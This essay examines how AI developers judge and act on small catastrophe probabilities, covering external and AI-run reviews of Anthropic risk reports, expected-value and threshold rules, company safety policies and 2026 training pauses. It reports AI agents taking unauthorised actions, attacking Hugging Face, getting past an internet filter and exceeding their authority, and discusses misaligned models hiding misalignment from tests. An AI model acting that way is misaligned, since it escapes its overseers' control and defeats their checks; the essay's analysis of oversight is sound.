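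METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, but it needs the company's cooperation to review private evidence. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. A reviewer who wants to see such material again has a reason to soften its criticism. METR (2026) nevertheless published serious objections to Anthropic's section on automated research.

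Readers still learn less from a favourable review when the reviewer depends on access. Suppose readers think a report has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed and expect reviewers to endorse 95% of sound reports. If a fully independent reviewer would endorse half of the flawed ones, an endorsement lowers the chance of a serious flaw to about 12%. If a reviewer worried about access would endorse 80% of the flawed ones, an endorsement lowers that chance only to about 17%.

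One remedy is to let someone other than the developer commission the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the risk reports. Zvi and The Next Web both note that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and Zvi would like it to next time.

### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic also had one of its own models review the August report. The Next Web reports that the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what Anthropic knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with an acknowledgment that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

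The review called the section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. Part of the section was more reassuring than the full record supported. A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic printed the criticisms, called them fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

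These criticisms are more useful than the praise. A well-behaved model would praise a good report, but a misaligned model would also have reason to praise one that rated it low-risk. Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, and if it could hide misalignment from Anthropic's tests, it could probably hide it in a review too. Staff can check a specific criticism whatever the model's motives, by finding out whether the data leaked or the incident happened. Claude had also read internal material that METR did not have when it reviewed the same section, so an outside reviewer could use Claude's criticisms to decide what to ask for.

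Models can also read far more than people can. After discovering that its biological-weapons filters had not run on contractors' chats, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

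Reading flagged transcripts can't show how many harmful ones the model missed, so staff would have to read a random sample of the exchanges it didn't flag. If they read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 in 1,000, which still allows for as many as 133,000 harmful exchanges. Planting known harmful examples would show directly how often Sonnet 5 misses them. Anthropic has already seen AI agents looking for break-ins miss the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

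A model's probability estimates need the same checks as a person's, and some of these checks are easier to run on a model. A developer can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail each time, whereas human evaluators would remember their earlier ratings. It could ask for the risk as a percentage and as odds, with and without the company's draft rating, or with a plain and a frightening description of the harm. If changing the format moved the answer from 1% to 1 in 100,000, neither figure would deserve much trust. A consistent answer could still be wrong, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their answers would not remove those mistakes.

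## How a small probability becomes a decision

Once evaluators have an estimate, somebody has to decide whether to release the model, pay for another safeguard or wait. The simplest rule compares expected values. A safeguard is worth its cost if

reduction in probability × loss > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and better monitoring would cut its probability by 1 in 10,000, for example from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The monitoring is then worth up to $1 billion. But evaluators rarely know the reduction that precisely. If it could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand, the monitoring is worth anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion. If the monitoring costs $1 billion, a company can't tell whether it is worth buying.

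The size of the loss is uncertain too. A loss of $10 trillion is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would be a loss of $800 trillion even at $1 million per life. Cutting its probability by 1 in 10,000 would then be worth $80 billion.

The decision also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so if it considers only its own losses, it should pay no more than $100 million for monitoring that is worth $1 billion to everyone together. Liability law can't make the company bear the remaining losses, because a bankrupt company can't pay them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees with Dario Amodei that governments need to regulate AI companies as well as hold them liable.

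### Whether to wait for more evidence

When the possible answers are so far apart, it may pay to find out more before deciding. Suppose the monitoring costs $1 billion, and evaluators think it is equally likely to be worth $10 million or $10 billion. Its expected worth is about $5 billion, so the company should buy it. A study that revealed the true figure would save the company from a bad purchase half the time, which makes the study worth

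0.5 × ($1 billion − $10 million) = $495 million

If the study costs less than this, including the cost of any delay to the release, the company should do it first.

A less reliable study may be worth nothing. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time, a discouraging result still leaves a 10% chance that the monitoring is worth $10 billion. The monitoring's expected value is then 0.1 × $10 billion + 0.9 × $10 million, or $1.009 billion, so the company should buy it anyway. If the study is right 99% of the time, the expected value after a discouraging result is only about $110 million, and the company should not buy the monitoring.

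More evidence is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. Another thousand tests that a misaligned model would recognise as tests might cost millions and leave the evaluators' estimate unchanged. The money would be better spent measuring how often auditors miss an aim planted in a model, or how many incidents staff fail to notice.

The same reasoning can favour a release. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits, but its chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a thousand. The expected loss is about $5 billion, so the company should hold the model back. If a study could show which probability is right, the company could release the model in the safer case, which makes the study worth nearly $1 billion. A company that believes its model is safe should therefore be willing to pay for convincing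 evidence.

### Fixed limits

Many regulators set a limit on risk in advance instead of putting a price on each reduction in risk. Aviation authorities use the limit Littlewood and Strigini discussed, about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity.

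In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider whether AI companies should set risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a stated amount of harm. They compare these with capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. Risk thresholds are, in their view, more principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should eventually set the limits on risk.

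A risk limit has to specify the period and the set of models it covers. If regulators allowed each new model a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten developers each released five models a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 200 a year. Evaluators also need to know which estimate to compare with the limit. The hypothetical model's best estimate was 1 in 3,500, with a range from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 465, so it would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 if evaluators used the low end of the range but exceed it if they used the best estimate.

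A developer whose estimate is just below the limit has no reason to make even an easy improvement, and one whose estimate is just above it has a strong reason to understate the risk.

Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems, but they are hard to apply. When Anthropic announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it admitted that several models had come close to its thresholds without anyone being sure whether they had crossed them. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

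Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, has the same problem even though it includes a number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, the models might be on either side of the threshold.

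### Reasonable practicability and precaution

British safety law is more flexible. It requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which since a 1949 court ruling has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a regulator treated a cost of three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, a developer would have to buy the monitoring worth $1 billion at any price below $3 billion.

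Under this rule a developer can't stop reducing risk just because it is below a limit. It still has to estimate how much each precaution would reduce the risk, and the risk could remain large even after it takes every practicable precaution. The British regulator therefore also uses outer limits. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Companies in a competitive industry can also dispute what is practicable by arguing that a precaution would put them too far behind their rivals.

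People who distrust all these estimates may prefer a precautionary rule. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A strict version would forbid an activity until somebody showed it to be safe. Lifland (2026) comes close to the strict version in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and nobody to build existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to do it safely. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible.

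Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict precaution forbids every option, because doing nothing also has risks. Amodei (2026) argues similarly about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits in medicine and science. He believes people can make the risks "very small" but never zero, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi replies that Amodei explains neither why he believes the risks can be made that small nor how Anthropic would notice if he was wrong. The promise to stop would be much stronger if Amodei named an observation that would trigger it.

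Precautions are easier to accept when they impose little burden. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the company's biological threshold, it added the safeguards anyway and considered the burden reasonable. That precedent doesn't show what Anthropic would do if the only adequate precaution were to stop for a year.

### Anthropic's policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, it stopped making this promise unconditionally. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

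Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, distinguishes two ways of judging a risk. Absolute risk is the risk that remains from a threat after the company's safeguards. A marginal risk analysis estimates how much the company's own models add to the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

Suppose ten developers each add a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 1 in 1,000. If one withdraws and its customers move to the other nine, where serving them adds the same risk, the total doesn't change. Each of the ten can then truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, and nobody reduces the total. But if a careful developer withdraws and its customers move to a careless one that adds a 1 in 2,000 chance for the same work, the total rises to about 1 in 700. Anthropic's argument for continuing depends on the second case being realistic,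 and an outsider would need good information about Anthropic's competitors to check whether it is.

The policy partly guards against careless use of this argument. Anthropic must report the absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is small. If it thinks the risk across the industry is high and relies partly on a marginal analysis to justify going ahead, it must also publish a comparison with competitors and explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public. If the marginal analysis plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

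Anthropic sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, and even a "high" risk rating doesn't automatically stop anything. The company commits to delaying development only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold, and only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until its own argument matches theirs.

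These commitments don't cover the situation in which competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards, which Anthropic thinks likely enough to prepare for. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay. This is close to the British rule, except that no regulator enforces Anthropic's version.

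These definitions began to matter in November, when Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy applies the term "highly capable" to models, not companies. The filing may still bring Anthropic closer to the first situation, which includes models it will "imminently develop", but only if its competitors are well behind.

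Anthropic is considering a change to the policy to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

Critics disagree about whether the weaker promise is worse. In the list of criticisms that Zvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin faults Anthropic for giving up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. GovAI's argument is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the promise, but replacing the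 promise did some harm if Anthropic would have kept it in even one serious case.

### OpenAI's framework and the EU code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI doesn't say what probability of such harm is small enough. It lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research topics but sets no thresholds for them.

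The framework also accounts for marginal risk. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it announces the change publicly and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These terms may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

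The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is stricter in form. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A signatory must decide in advance what makes each systemic risk acceptable, including the risk of losing control of a model. It must define measurable tiers of risk and add a safety margin for uncertainty in its assessment. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

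This is closer to a true risk threshold than either company's policy, and the code makes no exception for a developer whose competitors are less careful. But each company writes its own criteria, so two signatories could both follow the code and accept risks that differ by a factor of a hundred. The safety margin at least lets evaluators allow for errors in their arguments, although the code doesn't say how large the margin should be.

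Amodei now wants legislation that would let a government block a release, or even internal training, if it posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over every use of it, because the science of risk assessment can't yet settle what is unacceptable.

### What developers did in 2026

Developers did slow down several times in 2026, but seldom because of a published risk rating.

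| Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (summer) | Incident: its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks (summer) | Incidents: its models took unauthorised actions |
| Anthropic continues developing models after raising its rating (August) | Judgement: misalignment risk was still "low" |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | Incident: an agent got round internet restrictions |
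| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Test results: the model exceeded its authority |
| Anthropic delays its next training run (November) | Judgement: the company wanted higher safety standards |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. Anthropic's pause affected unreleased models and followed two incidents reported in late July, one involving Mythos 5. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run in September after an agent got past its internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's pause to agents that had probed US government sites. On either account, OpenAI was responding to something its agents had already done.

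Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could act on this behaviour without first agreeing on a probability of catastrophe.

Anthropic's August rating was the clearest probability judgement of the year, although it was expressed in words. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, and The Indian Express reports that two newer internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between August and October. Anthropic's policy didn't require it to respond to "low" differently from "very low". The company's summer pause responded to some of the same incidents that led it to raise the rating, so it would be unfair to say that it ignored the higher risk, but the rating itself doesn't seem to have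 led to another pause.

The November delay is the best example of a developer acting before anything went wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident prompted this. The company wanted better security for the model's parameters and better alignment. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that it was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But Amodei did not say what probability of misalignment was too high to begin training in November, or what probability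 would be low enough to begin after the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The blog accepts that the company probably did move something. It notes that Anthropic had told investors in an October filing about a delay of more than a month, mainly to protect the model from theft, and that a false statement in such a filing would carry legal risk.

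Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each more advanced model to help develop the next. If the company keeps doing this, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from a model of future AI progress that nobody has been able to test, and they leave out any benefit from the extra security work.

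Incidents have more influence than estimates of small probabilities because an incident proves that a behaviour occurs and that a safeguard failed. Colleagues who disagree about a one-in-a-million risk can still agree to stop and fix something. Relying on incidents works for hazards that give warnings. But if a model with a hidden disposition waits for one good opportunity, there may be no smaller incident first, and only a judgement made in advance could prompt a pause.

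### When a probability is small enough to ignore

Philosophers have discussed a weakness of the expected-value rule outside the context of AI. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

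Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), concludes that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Someone who always follows expected value could end up poor and close to death after losing a series of gambles with tiny chances of success. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon had already proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and he thinks reasonable people may choose different ones.

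Hayden Wilkinson defends the opposite view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He calls a view fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of something good enough above a guaranteed modest good. He accepts that this sounds absurd but argues that rejecting it is worse, because people who reject it must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently. They must also sometimes rank two options one way while already knowing they would rank them differently after learning more.

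Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every theory has at least one problem of this kind. Suppose you have a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life, and somebody offers you a series of swaps. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²².

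Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every swap reckless, because that person has given up a guaranteed year for almost no chance of getting anything. Someone who refuses at some point is timid, because they turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first, which means denying that "better than" is transitive. Monton's rule is timid and Wilkinson's is reckless, so each of them can fairly object that the other's rule has strange implications.

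Most probabilities in AI risk reports are too large for this dispute to matter. One in a million is about two billion times Monton's threshold, and 1 in 3,500 is above even Buffon's. Buffon would have ignored a risk of one in a million, but his threshold of 1 in 10,000 looks much too high for a decision that affects everyone. An airline with 3,000 flights a day that accepted that chance of a crash on each flight would lose an aircraft every few days.

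Large enough stakes could bring the problem back. Someone who counts everyone who might live in the future could put a high value on even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. If a billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, there would be 10¹⁶ future people. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion would then save a million lives in expectation, but that probability is still far above Monton's threshold. At the threshold, the expected saving is only five lives. The two sides would disagree sharply only about larger futures or smaller probabilities, and evaluators have no good way to estimate either number in those cases.

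Anyone who ignores small probabilities also has to decide what counts as one decision. The invented assistant handles 3.65 billion tasks a year. If its chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a million a year, spread evenly over those tasks, the chance per task is about 1 in 3.65 quadrillion, which is below Monton's threshold. A company that considered each task separately could ignore the risk every time and still face the full one-in-a-million risk each year. But the company is deciding whether to deploy the assistant, so the probability to use is the one for the whole deployment.
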